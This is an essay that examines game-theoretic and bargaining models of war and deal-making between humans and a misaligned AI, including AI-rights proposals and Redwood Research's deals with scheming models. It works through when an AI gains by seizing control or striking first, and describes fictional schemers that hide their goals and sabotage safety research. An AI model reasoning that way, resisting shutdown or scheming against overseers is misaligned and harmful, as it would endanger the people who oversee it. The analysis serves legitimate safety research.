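# Assuming Rough Parity Between Humans and a Misaligned AI: When the Models Inform and When They Mislead

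## What it means to assume rough parity between humans and an AI

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The related field of bargaining theory studies how two parties divide something when either can walk away. Political scientists have long used both to study war between states, and some researchers now apply them to a possible conflict between humans and a misaligned AI, meaning an AI that pursues goals its developers or users do not want. These researchers have to choose a number for the chance that the AI would win, but no such war has happened, so they have no record to base it on.

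Papers that model conflict between humans and an AI assume very different chances of winning. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) uses the example of a fight in which one side has a 50 percent chance of winning and the fighting destroys 20 percent of what is at stake. This is a case of rough parity, a balance of power in which each side has a real chance of winning and would lose a lot by fighting. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, instead assumes that any attempt by the AI to seize control succeeds, "to keep the analysis simple".

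The choice can change a model's conclusion. In Saklakov's worked example, the AI earns one unit of reward per time step, values each step at 99 percent of the one before, and faces a 1 percent chance per step that humans permanently shut it down. Cooperating is worth about 50 units to the AI. Seizing control ends the shutdown risk and is worth 99 units minus the cost of the takeover, so the AI does better by seizing control unless the cost exceeds about 49 units. If a takeover attempt instead has even odds of success and failure means shutdown, the attempt is worth 49.5 units minus its cost, and the AI does slightly better by cooperating even if that cost is zero. But this result depends on the shutdown risk. If the risk doubles to 2 percent per step, cooperating is worth only about 34 units, and the AI again does better by attempting a takeover if the cost is low enough.

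### What an assumption is for

Every model contains statements that are false if read as descriptions of the world. Mäki's *The truth of false idealizations in modeling* works through a standard example from economics, the assumption that an economy is closed, with no imports or exports. Hardly any economy is closed, but economists who make this assumption may mean quite different things by it.

Economists who leave foreign trade out of a model may mean that it makes too little difference to matter for the question at hand. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, called this a negligibility assumption. Whether it holds depends on the case and on how much accuracy the user needs. Mäki thinks that ignoring trade when forecasting inflation is more likely to be safe for the United States than for Finland. Alternatively, economists may mean that the model covers only economies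 with little or no trade, which Musgrave called a domain assumption. Economists who make this assumption claim nothing about other economies.

An assumption can also produce a model's result. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), the economist Robert Solow called an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions depend sensitively on it, and held that crucial assumptions should be reasonably realistic. Mäki thinks that "this makes the problem tractable" may accurately describe how modellers work, but does not by itself justify the assumption.

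Assuming even odds can play any of these roles, depending on the conclusion an analyst draws. One possible conclusion is that some peaceful settlement exists which both sides prefer to war. According to the lecture notes in Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War*, this holds whenever war is costly, whatever the odds, so assuming even odds is a harmless simplification. If the analyst adds that the results concern only AIs that neither lose easily nor win easily, the assumption limits the scope of the results. If the analyst concludes that humans and the AI would settle on something near an equal split, that conclusion may follow mostly from the even odds.

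It is often hard to know in advance whether a conclusion depends on a particular assumption. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, describe the usual way to find out, which is to change the assumption and derive the result again. The conclusion is robust to that assumption if it still follows, and depends on it otherwise.

### Misaligned AI and its three classes of power

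An AI can be misaligned in ordinary ways, without malice. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of an AI that engineers trained to race a boat in a video game. They rewarded it for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets over and over. Misalignment also comes in degrees. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, represents it by the weight, between 0 and 1, that the AI's choices give to human welfare. Saklakov uses a sharper definition, under which an AI is misaligned if its reward includes no penalty for harming or disempowering humans.

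Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems into three classes by power. Humans can reliably control a low-power AI, however much its goals conflict with theirs. Their example is GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that its owner could switch off at once. A high-power AI could reliably overpower humanity if it chose to. A moderate-power AI has some chance of escaping or ending human control, but all-out conflict would be a real gamble for it. They describe this middle class as roughly human-level "with large error bars in both directions".

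These classes describe a relation between an AI and the humans around it, so testing the AI's abilities is not enough to determine its class. Salib and Goldstein think that even some superintelligent systems might not count as high power, because they could still find humans useful. Goldstein openly limits where the results apply, holding that strategic models of conflict do not fit the extreme case, which he compares to humans stepping on ant-hills.

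### The vocabulary of conflict and bargaining

A payoff matrix is a table of what each side gets for every pair of choices. Goldstein gives one for a war in which each side can fight without limits or hold back. With humans choosing the row and the AI the column, and the human payoff first in each cell, it looks like this:

| | AI: total war | AI: limited war |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
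| Humans: limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

(A "payoff" to an AI implies nothing about feelings. It summarises which outcomes the system reliably acts to bring about.)

If humans expect the AI to wage total war, their best choice is to do the same, since 0.1 is more than 0. If they expect restraint, their best choice is to hold back, since 0.4 is more than 0.3. The same is true for the AI, so each side wants to hold back only if it trusts the other to do so. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by switching alone. This game has two, one where both sides fight without limits and one where both hold back. Game theorists call it a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

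If the payoff for total war against a restrained opponent rises from 0.3 to 0.5, total war becomes a dominant strategy, meaning it beats restraint whatever the other side does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides choose total war and get 0.1 each, although both would have got 0.4 by holding back. Salib and Goldstein build their model on a prisoner's dilemma but accept that a stag hunt is another way to set up the problem.

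The table represents parity through symmetry, so swapping the two players changes nothing. It contains no probability of winning. Salib and Goldstein mention one way the symmetry could break. Humans start with more resources, so an AI that holds back while humans attack might do worse than humans would in the reverse case.

Bargaining models let the sides strike a deal and assume they fight if they don't. In the earlier example, with even odds and a war that destroys a fifth of the resources, fighting is worth half of the remaining 0.8 to each side, or 0.4. This pair of values is called the disagreement point. The AI will refuse any share below 0.4, and humans will refuse to give up more than 0.6, so the bargaining range, the divisions that both prefer to fighting, runs from 0.4 to 0.6 for the AI. If the AI were certain to win, the range would run from 0.8 to 1.

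Mohseni distinguishes the disagreement point from the "no-interaction baseline", which is each party's situation in the absence of the other. If humans held the whole pot before the AI existed, a deal that leaves them with half makes them better off than fighting would, but much worse off than they were before.

A commitment problem arises when a side that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. Suppose the AI's odds of winning a war are even this year and will be 90 percent next year, and that a war this year would permanently decide the outcome. The AI offers an equal split for both years. But next year humans could expect only 0.08 from fighting, and the AI would never need to leave them more than 0.28. Humans who foresee this may prefer to fight now for an expected 0.4, even though both sides would do better if the AI could bind itself to the equal split.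 Parity at one date is therefore little reason to expect a peaceful deal if the odds are changing.

### Four things "parity" can mean

So far parity has meant equal odds of winning. This is the natural reading in a bargaining model, since Goldstein defines power there as the chance of victory. In ordinary speech, parity can also mean that the two sides have equal resources, such as money, computers, factories and people. It can mean that they are equally able to hurt each other, or that they depend equally on each other's cooperation.

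An AI can have few resources and little chance of winning a fight with humans, yet still be able to do great damage. Salib and Goldstein point out that even an AI less intelligent than humans could copy itself instantly and work around the clock, and that the dangers include cyberattacks and bioterrorism. An AI of this kind running on a few rented servers might have perhaps a 10 percent chance of ending up in charge, but fighting it might destroy 80 percent of everything. If everything is worth 1 before the fight, fighting is worth 0.02 to the AI and 0.18 to humans, so humans would concede up to 0.82 to avoid it. At the same odds, if the fight destroyed only 20 percent, they would concede at most 0.28. The AI might not get such terms, because it too would accept almost any deal to avoid a fight.

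An AI might be able to defeat any army and still rely on people to make its chips and run its power stations. Mohseni divides human leverage into what humans can withhold from the AI and the harm they can do to it. Whether trade could leave both sides better off than they would be without each other depends on how much of the AI's output would disappear without human cooperation, compared with the share of resources that humans need. For a given level of dependence, the AI's raw capability makes no difference.

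The ability to impose costs differs because Mohseni measures it relative to everything the AI can produce. An attack that destroys 10 units eliminates half the output of an AI that produces 20, but only 1% of the output of one that produces 1,000. Humans could therefore lose parity in this sense as the AI's capacity grew, even with the same weapons.

It follows that evidence for one kind of parity may be weak evidence for another. Someone who defends even odds by pointing out that humans still run the power stations has mostly given a reason to believe in mutual need. (The two can be linked, of course: an AI that cannot keep the electricity on may be unable to win anything worth having.)

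### One player on each side

All of these examples treat "humans" as one player and "the AI" as another. Salib and Goldstein take this practice from the study of war, where models routinely treat a whole country as a single actor. They also defend it for AI specifically, arguing that millions of copies of one system would behave like a single decision-maker if they shared the same goals and could coordinate, and that the first human-level system might draw investment away from its rivals. Goldstein, writing alone, thinks even poorly coordinated AIs could fight something like a guerrilla war.

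The simplification seems harder to defend on the human side. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that a company that shuts down a misaligned AI keeps the benefits, while most of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else. A single payoff for "humans" hides that split, so it also hides a reason the company might shut down the AI when humanity as a whole would prefer that it didn't. Mohseni finds a related problem with leverage. If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several interchangeable groups, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff, however badly the AI needs the input. Whoever controls a chokepoint, such as the supply of chips, then has the leverage, and the rest of humanity may have none.

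Two-player models also leave out people who side with the AI, conflict between AIs built by rival groups, and change within the AI population. Mohseni shows that if AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep, variants that leave less for humans can displace the others unless someone reliably penalises them. The balance of power also depends on which humans are counted, since an AI could be roughly as strong as its developer's security team but far weaker than a government.

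### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

Economists disagree about what to do with models whose assumptions look doubtful. Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, objects to models whose assumptions have little connection to reality but whose conclusions people apply to the real economy without enough scrutiny. Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, reply that one should test such models against data instead of rejecting them beforehand. There has been no war between humans and AI to provide data for a direct test, so the evidence on parity has to be indirect.

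Analysts can use formal models to test which conclusions hold when the odds change, but not to find the actual odds. Laboratory experiments on unequal bargaining can test whether people in weak positions get as little as theory predicts, although both sides are human and the stakes are usually small. The history of conflict between unequal states can help show how the odds of winning differ from the balance of resources, because it includes cases where the side with far less won or got good terms. Measurements of AI progress can help estimate how long an AI might remain in the moderate-power class, but Goldstein notes that there is no obvious way to turn a test score into a chance of victory. In nuclear strategy, economics and climate research, researchers have sometimes studied a convenient or revealing situation instead of the likely one. Others can now judge how well that worked, though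 these cases contain no information about AI.

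## Models built for an AI of moderate power

Under current law an AI system is property, and its owner can retrain or delete it at will. Salib and Goldstein conclude that violent conflict with capable, misaligned AIs would probably be less likely if the law let those AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. Their argument, which applies only to AIs of moderate power, uses what they believe is the first formal game-theoretic model of competition between humans and capable, misaligned AIs.

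### Why the middle of the range

They focus on moderate-power AI partly because changing the law could make little difference in the other cases. Low-power systems are "too weak to care much about", and high-power ones are "too strong to do much about". This reason would hold even if moderate-power systems were unlikely ever to exist, because it depends only on where a change in the law could alter the outcome.

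The other reason is that Salib and Goldstein expect moderate-power systems to prevail in the short and medium term. They support this forecast with their discussion of human labour, where they argue that AIs could find human workers useful long after surpassing them at every task. That argument is about trade and includes no estimate of how fast AI is improving or how soon an AI could win a war.

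The article also changes where it draws the line between moderate and high power. At first, a high-power AI is one that could reliably overpower humanity. Later, the term covers only AIs that would lose nothing significant by attacking humans and would gain nothing by trading with them. An AI that would certainly win a war but would rather pay humans to maintain its servers has high power by the first definition and moderate power by the second. The second definition makes it much easier to believe that moderate-power AI will be around for a long time, because it counts AIs that are nowhere near parity with humans in a fight.

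### The game without rights

The model starts from a "state of nature" in which each side can attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side for good, because anything less would invite a devastating response. For humans, it includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The human payoff comes first in each cell:

| | AI: attack | AI: ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
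| Humans: ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs reflect the beliefs that attackers have the advantage in such a war and that fighting is very destructive. A one-sided attack destroys a sixth of the combined 6,000 that peace would have left, and a mutual attack destroys two thirds.

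An obvious remedy would be to forbid humans to delete AIs. Salib and Goldstein consider a law that protects AIs from the worst treatment but still lets owners keep them working for human ends. The law in effect gives the AI some of the humans' 5,000. If an AI that obeys gets 1,500, that is more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. Humans keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone, so neither side attacks.

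But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the law can't work, because it has to leave the AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000 with only 3,999 to share. Salib and Goldstein consider this sensitivity to the payoffs a serious defect of such laws. That seems right, and it is fair to hold their own proposal to the same standard.

### How trade changes the game

The proposal relies on small, repeated exchanges, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce a contract like that, but a contract not to go to war would be worthless because a breach would leave no court to enforce it. In the trade game, each completed exchange gives each side 3, compared with 1 if nobody delivers. A successful surprise attack would bring the attacker 5,000, but it would end the game, while trade can go on. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned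 5,001.

Trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each side still does best to attack if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein would therefore rather grant AIs rights too early than too late, to show them that humans intend to trade.

The result also requires that the two sides not know when the trading will end. If they knew which round was the last, each would attack in that round, since 5,000 is more than 3. Each would then have reason to attack one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Salib and Goldstein accept this condition and think it plausible that trade would have no fixed end.

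They also cite research on trade between groups of people. One literature survey found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is some evidence that trade can promote peace, but nobody in these studies was about to become vastly more capable than their trading partners.

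### Whether rights would mostly lower the risk

Salib and Goldstein also claim that where rights make any difference, they are much more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. Humans can control a low-power AI whether or not it has rights, and a high-power AI has no reason to keep to any arrangement with humans, so rights can only make a difference for an AI of moderate power. Without rights, such an AI would almost certainly attack, so granting them cannot make conflict much more likely and at worst postpones it.

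Postponing war could still leave humans worse off, because the AI might use the time to buy computing power and improve itself, and humans could then lose a war they might have won earlier. Salib and Goldstein think this is the less likely outcome, because the AI would have to start in the middle range, turn its rights into power, and gain so much power that humans could no longer threaten or benefit it.

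This argument's main premise, that an AI without rights would almost certainly attack, comes from the matrix. If the premise is true, nearly anything that delays an attack looks like an improvement. But perhaps humans and an AI without rights could coexist uneasily for years, with neither side confident enough to attack. In that case, rights could make a conflict more likely as well as more damaging.

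Besides the stag hunt, Salib and Goldstein mention chicken as an alternative model of the state of nature. In that game, a side that expects an attack does better to give way. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these games to escape. Using the hardest game is a sensible way to test whether a remedy is strong enough, but a poor way to test whether it does harm, because a worse outcome without rights makes granting them look better by comparison.

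### Unequal sides

The article describes its subject as a very wide "middle" range of AI capabilities, yet its matrix treats the two sides as exact equals. If the AI were stronger, and this shortened the war, a mutual attack could leave a total of 4,000 instead of 2,000. If the AI could expect 90 percent of this, it would get 3,600 and humans would get 400, with the other payoffs unchanged.

Both sides still attack, but this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma because only the humans would prefer peace. The AI now gets 3,600 from war and 3,000 from peace.

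The prisoner's dilemma depends on the destructiveness of war as well as on the AI's odds of winning. If a war left only 2,000, even an AI that was certain to win would prefer peace. If it left 4,000, the AI would prefer war once its expected share passed 75 percent. The odds and the destructiveness would probably change together, since an AI that could win easily could presumably also win with little destruction.

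Peace on other terms could still leave both sides better off than war, for example if the AI got 4,500 of the 6,000 and humans got 1,500. But humans would have to give the AI half of the 3,000 they get from peace in the original game, and no such transfer takes place when the two sides simply ignore each other.

The trade result holds up better. A successful surprise attack is still worth 5,000, so 1,667 rounds of trade still beat it for both sides. But the AI, as the stronger side, now needs more trust to choose trade over attack, and humans need less. Suppose a future of trade is worth 10,000 to each side. In the equal game, the AI does better by trading as long as it puts the chance of a human attack below about 83 percent. In the unequal game this threshold falls to about 58 percent, because an AI that fights back can now expect 3,600 instead of 1,000. For humans the threshold rises to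 about 93 percent.

### Trade that might not last

The calculation of 1,667 rounds gives distant gains the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting later gains would generally mean that cooperation needs more rounds. This is true only for very small discounts. If each round counts for 0.01 percent less than the one before, about 1,820 rounds are enough, and at 0.05 percent it takes about 3,580. At 0.1 percent, no number of rounds is enough, because the total gain can never exceed 3,000.

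Humans might discount the future because they are impatient, but they also have to allow for the AI becoming overwhelmingly powerful. Let *h* be the chance of this in each round, and suppose that humans get nothing afterwards. Trade then lasts 1/*h* rounds on average, so humans' expected gain is 3/*h*. This exceeds 5,000 only if *h* is below 0.06 percent. If the risk is higher, humans do better by attacking the AI, even if it is trading with them peacefully.

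How demanding this is depends on the length of a round, which the model leaves open. If a round is a day, the limit works out at about a 20 percent chance per year. If it is a week, the limit is about 3 percent. It may be easier to think in yearly amounts. If a year of trade gives humans a tenth of what a successful surprise attack would, then the chance that the AI becomes overwhelming has to stay below about 10 percent per year. (The assumption that humans end up with nothing is harsh. If they could count on keeping something worth 2,000, the limit per round would rise from 0.06 to 0.1 percent.)

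Rights leave humans better off than no rights as long as *h* is below 0.3 percent, because trade is then worth more to humans than the 1,000 they would get from mutual war. When *h* is between 0.06 and 0.3 percent, humans would gain from a lasting truce but would also have a reason to break it. The AI would be willing to wait, since it expects to be stronger later. But it can work out that humans have a reason to attack, which gives it a reason to strike first.

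Salib and Goldstein call this problem the Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed a war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power. They raise it as an objection to laws that only protect AIs from deletion, and say that trade avoids the trap because it creates new value for both sides. With these numbers, trade avoids the trap only if the AI's power grows slowly enough relative to the gains from trade.

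### The replies

Several of their other arguments bear on how long trade could last. The best developed is about comparative advantage, the idea that it can pay to hire someone who is worse than you at a job. In their example, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. She hires an accountant to do it for $300, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

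Similarly, an AI that is better than humans at everything might still pay them to look after its servers, so that it can use its computing power for something more valuable. Whether it would do so depends on which resource it is short of. Humans can live without advanced computer chips, so an AI that lacks chips could keep employing people. An AI that lacks energy would have a reason to take over the power supply and let people starve, as Salib and Goldstein themselves point out. They think a very capable AI would tend to remove such shortages, for instance by developing fusion power.

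Comparative advantage is a reason to expect that human work would be worth something to the AI. Whether trading beats seizing what humans own is a separate matter, and that depends on what a war would cost. The lawyer cannot simply take the accountant's house. (Mohseni has a further objection to relying on trade, which concerns how much the AI needs from humans.)

Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, buy weapons or invest in political influence, and it could require them to disclose how they use their computing power. An AI that owns property has something to lose, so fines could deter it. Courts would base these fines on how much a violation helped the AI towards uncontrollable power, so a fine could be large even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs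 any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private.

The remaining suggestion is to strengthen human defences. An off-switch that worked only some of the time would still make an attack risky for the AI. A system that could cripple advanced chip production in an emergency might harm an AI badly but people only modestly.

If these measures worked, they would lower *h* or keep war expensive for the AI. They are meant to keep an AI within the middle range, and they depend on humans still being able to detect and punish violations. The model shows what could be gained if the measures succeed, but not whether they would. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that some of their results are sensitive to the payoffs they chose.

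### A bleaker view of the same range

Writing alone, Goldstein also assumes an AI with broadly human-level power, but doubts that peace would hold. The paper accepts that some settlement would always be better for both sides than war, but gives reasons why humans and AIs might fail to agree on one, or fail to keep it. (It misprints the upper end of the bargaining range as the second side's payoff from war. The correct figure is 1 minus that payoff. At even odds, the printed formula would shrink the range to a single point.)

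One reason the two sides may fail to reach a deal is that they may disagree about who would win a war. AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and both sides have an incentive to bluff. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything. If the AI puts its own chances of winning at 70 percent and humans put theirs at 60 percent, the AI will hold out for 56 percent of the total and humans for 48 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent, so no deal is possible. With this level of destruction, a deal fails whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 percent.

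Goldstein suspects that many people would see AIs as permanently docile and treat a human victory as certain. They would then hold out for 0.8, and an AI that put its chances of winning above 25 percent would fight. Such disagreements are presumably more likely when the real odds are in the middle, because an overwhelming advantage is easier to recognise.

Another reason is that AIs are likely to grow stronger, which creates a commitment problem. Developers can add data and computing power, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AIs may come to improve themselves. Goldstein relies mainly on the political scientist Jack Levy's work on preventive wars, which a declining power starts before its rival can grow stronger. Goldstein adds that some of the most obvious things to bargain over would themselves change the balance of power. For example, accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI, while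 permission to improve itself even a little would strengthen it.

The paper's last main reason concerns how far a war would escalate. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies limit wars by stopping at points both sides can recognise without discussion, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. These limits work best when each side has something similar to protect. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating some symmetry, for example by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a particular group of computers.

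The conclusions in this section seem less sensitive to the assumption of even odds than the prisoner's dilemma is, though none of them includes a probability of war. The argument about growing power starts with an AI of moderate power and predicts that its power will not stay moderate. The argument about escalation depends on how different the two sides are, and would apply at many different odds.

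The two papers are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Goldstein recommends trade and property rights as one way to make war less likely, and also recommends capping increases in AI capabilities. If the cap failed, the growth described in this paper would be the kind of change that makes *h* too high for the trade model.

### Deals with AIs too weak to take over

Other researchers want to bargain with AIs before they reach anything like parity. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, Redwood Research, 2025) defines schemers as AIs that strategically hide their misaligned goals from their developers. An early schemer has at most about a 1 percent chance of ending up with significant control over the future, either through its own efforts or through a successor that shares its goals.

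In one fictional scenario, an AI company in March 2028 has a misaligned model that can do all of its software engineering. The model quietly sabotages safety research but never tries to take over, because it expects to fail. In December the company deploys a stronger misaligned model, which leads to a takeover. A deal with the earlier model might have prevented the takeover.

Under such a deal, the company would donate to a foundation that represented the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop its sabotage and report any security flaws it knew about. The foundation would probably hold most of the money until humans had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its word. The AI has a reason to accept because its developers will soon replace it, and the next misaligned model may want something quite different.

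An invented example shows why this could work even for an AI that cares only about its share of the future. Suppose the early AI has a 1 percent chance of taking over, a later AI has a 30 percent chance, and humans otherwise stay in control. Suppose also that by helping humans, the early AI would give up its own chance and cut the later AI's to 10 percent. If humans promised it 5 percent of whatever they kept, its expected share would rise from 1 percent to 4.5 percent, and the human share would rise from 69 percent to 85.5 percent. The AI would gain even if it thought humans had only a one in four chance of keeping the promise.

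Humans can make deals with early schemers while giving up little, because the AI is weak. If the early AI had an even chance of taking over by itself, it would want at least half of the future in return for not trying.

Redwood Research considers credibility the main obstacle. An AI cannot sue a company that breaks its promise, and researchers often tell AIs things that are false. Transformer's news article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes further difficulties. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood, expects AIs to be wary of them because developers have a strong incentive to trick an AI into confessing. An agreement with one copy of a model may not bind the others. Paying for evidence of past scheming might encourage an AI to scheme in order to have something to sell. Salib points out in the same article that even an honest deal could be bad for the AI, since its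 developers might respond to a confession by modifying it or refusing to deploy it.

Timing could also rule out deals. Developers don't need to offer a deal to models they can fully control, and they may have nothing acceptable to offer models strong enough to take over. Early deals require a model between these two levels of ability, and a large jump from one generation to the next could skip that stage.

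There is a little experimental evidence on whether AIs respond to such offers. Transformer reports a test by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, which makes Claude. They gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object openly to tasks it did not want to do, along with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to take its objections to Fish, who works on model welfare. The test suggests that an offer can change what a model does. It provides very little evidence about what an AI that could plausibly win a conflict would accept, because Claude 3 Opus had no such prospect.

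Training might make stronger AIs willing to settle for less. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value extra resources less the more they already have, so that they would choose a guaranteed $40 over a 50 percent chance of $100. An AI that valued resources by their square root would accept a guaranteed quarter of all resources instead of a 50 percent chance of getting them all. With a 90 percent chance of winning, it would still want 81 percent. Such training might therefore make deals feasible some way into the moderate-power range, if it worked on an AI whose other goals had come out wrong.

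### Different meanings of the middle

All of this work concerns AIs that are neither harmless nor unstoppable, but the systems in question differ a great deal:

| | AIs covered | AI's chance of winning | Change in the balance of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salib and Goldstein | Humans cannot reliably control them, but war still costs them something or trade still benefits them | Even in their worked example of a war | None within the game |
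| Goldstein | Broadly human-level AIs | Even in the main example | AIs grow stronger, perhaps suddenly |
| Redwood Research | Schemers that developers will soon replace | About 1 percent or less | Stronger successors arrive |

Transformer describes the AIs that might accept a deal as capable enough to try to seize power but not sure to succeed. Read literally, this description includes AIs with anywhere from a 1 percent to a 99 percent chance of success.

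The share an AI would accept to avoid a war depends heavily on its chance of winning. Suppose the AI cares only about its expected share, and war would destroy a fifth of everything. With a 1 percent chance of winning, it would settle for 0.8 percent of the total. At even odds it would want 40 percent, and with a 90 percent chance it would want 72 percent. If an early schemer accepted a small share, that would therefore tell a developer little about an AI at rough parity, which could want fifty times as much.

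## What bargaining theory predicts as one side grows stronger

A standard model of war between states predicts what share an AI would accept at different odds of winning. Salib and Goldstein's payoff matrix gives the two sides identical positions, but this model works for any odds. An analyst can raise the AI's chance of winning, hold everything else fixed, and see which conclusions change.

### A deal always exists, but its terms follow the odds

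The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when both sides could avoid the costs of war by agreeing on its likely result in advance. In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 or fight over it at even odds, at a cost of $20 each. Fighting would leave each player with $30 on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that.

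Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, expresses the cost as a fraction of whatever is at stake. Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning and *d* the fraction that war destroys. War is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AI and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humans. In any deal that both prefer to war, the human share lies between

(1 − *d*)(1 − *p*) and 1 − (1 − *d*)*p*.

With *d* at 0.2, the range of possible deals gives humans 40 to 60 percent at even odds, but only 8 to 28 percent if the AI has a 90 percent chance of winning. The range stays 20 points wide because its width always equals *d*, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. Parity therefore affects how much humans get from a deal, but not whether one exists.

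In practice, *d* would probably fall as *p* rose. If *p* is 0.99 and *d* is 0.01, the human share is between about 1 and 2 percent. It is a robust result that a settlement both sides prefer to war still exists, but that settlement can leave humans so little that most people would call it a defeat.

Even odds do not guarantee a fair deal. In Fearon's model, war can cost one side more than the other. Suppose the two sides have even odds of winning $100, but war would cost the AI $2 and humans $40, perhaps because the AI has backup copies in many places. The AI will then refuse anything below $48, while humans will accept anything above $10. Evenly splitting the $42 saved by avoiding war would give the AI $69 and humans $31.

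Fearon's result also assumes that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over. Powell argues that a better deal than war exists even if they can't. If they were fighting over a single off-switch, for example, they could avoid the destruction of war by drawing lots for it, with the AI's chance of winning the draw equal to its chance of winning a war. But the loser would have to accept the result, and an AI that lost the draw but had a 90 percent chance of winning a war would have a strong reason to fight anyway.

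When the odds are fully known, the threatened side in this model always prefers to concede, however much it has to give up. Powell thinks this is a strange account of 1939, when British leaders became more willing to fight as they learned more about what Hitler wanted. Humans who learned that an AI had a 99 percent chance of winning might also refuse to settle for 1 or 2 percent of everything. Refusing would be a mistake if they cared only about their expected share, but people may care about other things.

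### Where in the range the deal falls

The best-known way to pick one point in the bargaining range is the Nash solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. If each side values resources in proportion to their amount, each gets what war would have given it plus half of what the two sides together save by avoiding war. The human share is then (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) + *d*/2. With *d* at 0.2, humans get 50 percent at even odds and 18 percent if the AI has a 90 percent chance of winning.

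Nash derived this solution from a few axioms, including symmetry, which requires that two sides in interchangeable positions get equal amounts. A model can therefore vary each side's odds of winning a war and still assume parity in bargaining ability. The weighted form of the solution drops this axiom and can give humans a fraction of the savings other than half. If they get a fifth, their share at *p* = 0.9 falls from 18 to 12 percent. The weight matters less when war destroys less, because there is less to save. With *d* at 0.01, changing the weight can move the human share by at most one percentage point.

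In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled the process of haggling. One side makes an offer, and the other either accepts it or makes a counteroffer in the next round. Each round of delay makes the eventual deal worth less. The first proposer does best by offering exactly what the other side could get by refusing and waiting, and the other side accepts at once.

If each round of delay reduces a deal's value to each side by 10 percent, the first proposer gets about 53 percent. If the reduction is 10 percent for humans but only 1 percent for the AI, an AI that proposes first gets about 92 percent. This model includes no threat of war, so the AI's whole advantage comes from patience. Humans could also have this advantage, because the early schemers that Redwood Research wants to bargain with expect their developers to replace them soon and so have reason to hurry. When the rounds are very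 short, the first proposer's advantage disappears and the result approaches the weighted Nash solution, with the more patient side getting the larger weight.

In this kind of haggling, war is what Fearon calls an outside option, something a side can choose instead of continuing to talk. According to the outside-option principle, war changes the deal only if it is worth more to a side than the deal that side would otherwise get. Suppose the two sides are equally patient and would otherwise split the stakes equally. If the AI has a 60 percent chance of winning, war is worth 48 percent of the stakes to it. It would get 50 percent by talking, so its threat to fight is not credible. If it has a 90 percent chance, war is worth 72 percent, and humans have to offer that much. Humans keep the remaining 28 percent, and their own option of fighting doesn't change the deal because it is worth only 8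 percent to them.

The table compares the two rules when war destroys 20 percent of everything:

| AI's chance of winning | Human share in any deal | Nash solution | War as an outside option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40–60% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 32–52% | 42% | 50% |
| 70% | 24–44% | 34% | 44% |
| 90% | 8–28% | 18% | 28% |
| 99% | 1–21% | 11% | 21% |

If war is an outside option, the equal split survives until the AI's chance of winning passes 62.5 percent, so assuming exactly even odds may not change the prediction. Under the Nash solution, the humans' share falls by 0.8 percentage points for each point the AI's chance of winning rises, with no such threshold. The Nash solution with conflict as the disagreement point seems more suitable if the two sides are already sabotaging each other while they negotiate. If they leave each other alone or trade in the meantime, war looks more like an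 outside option.

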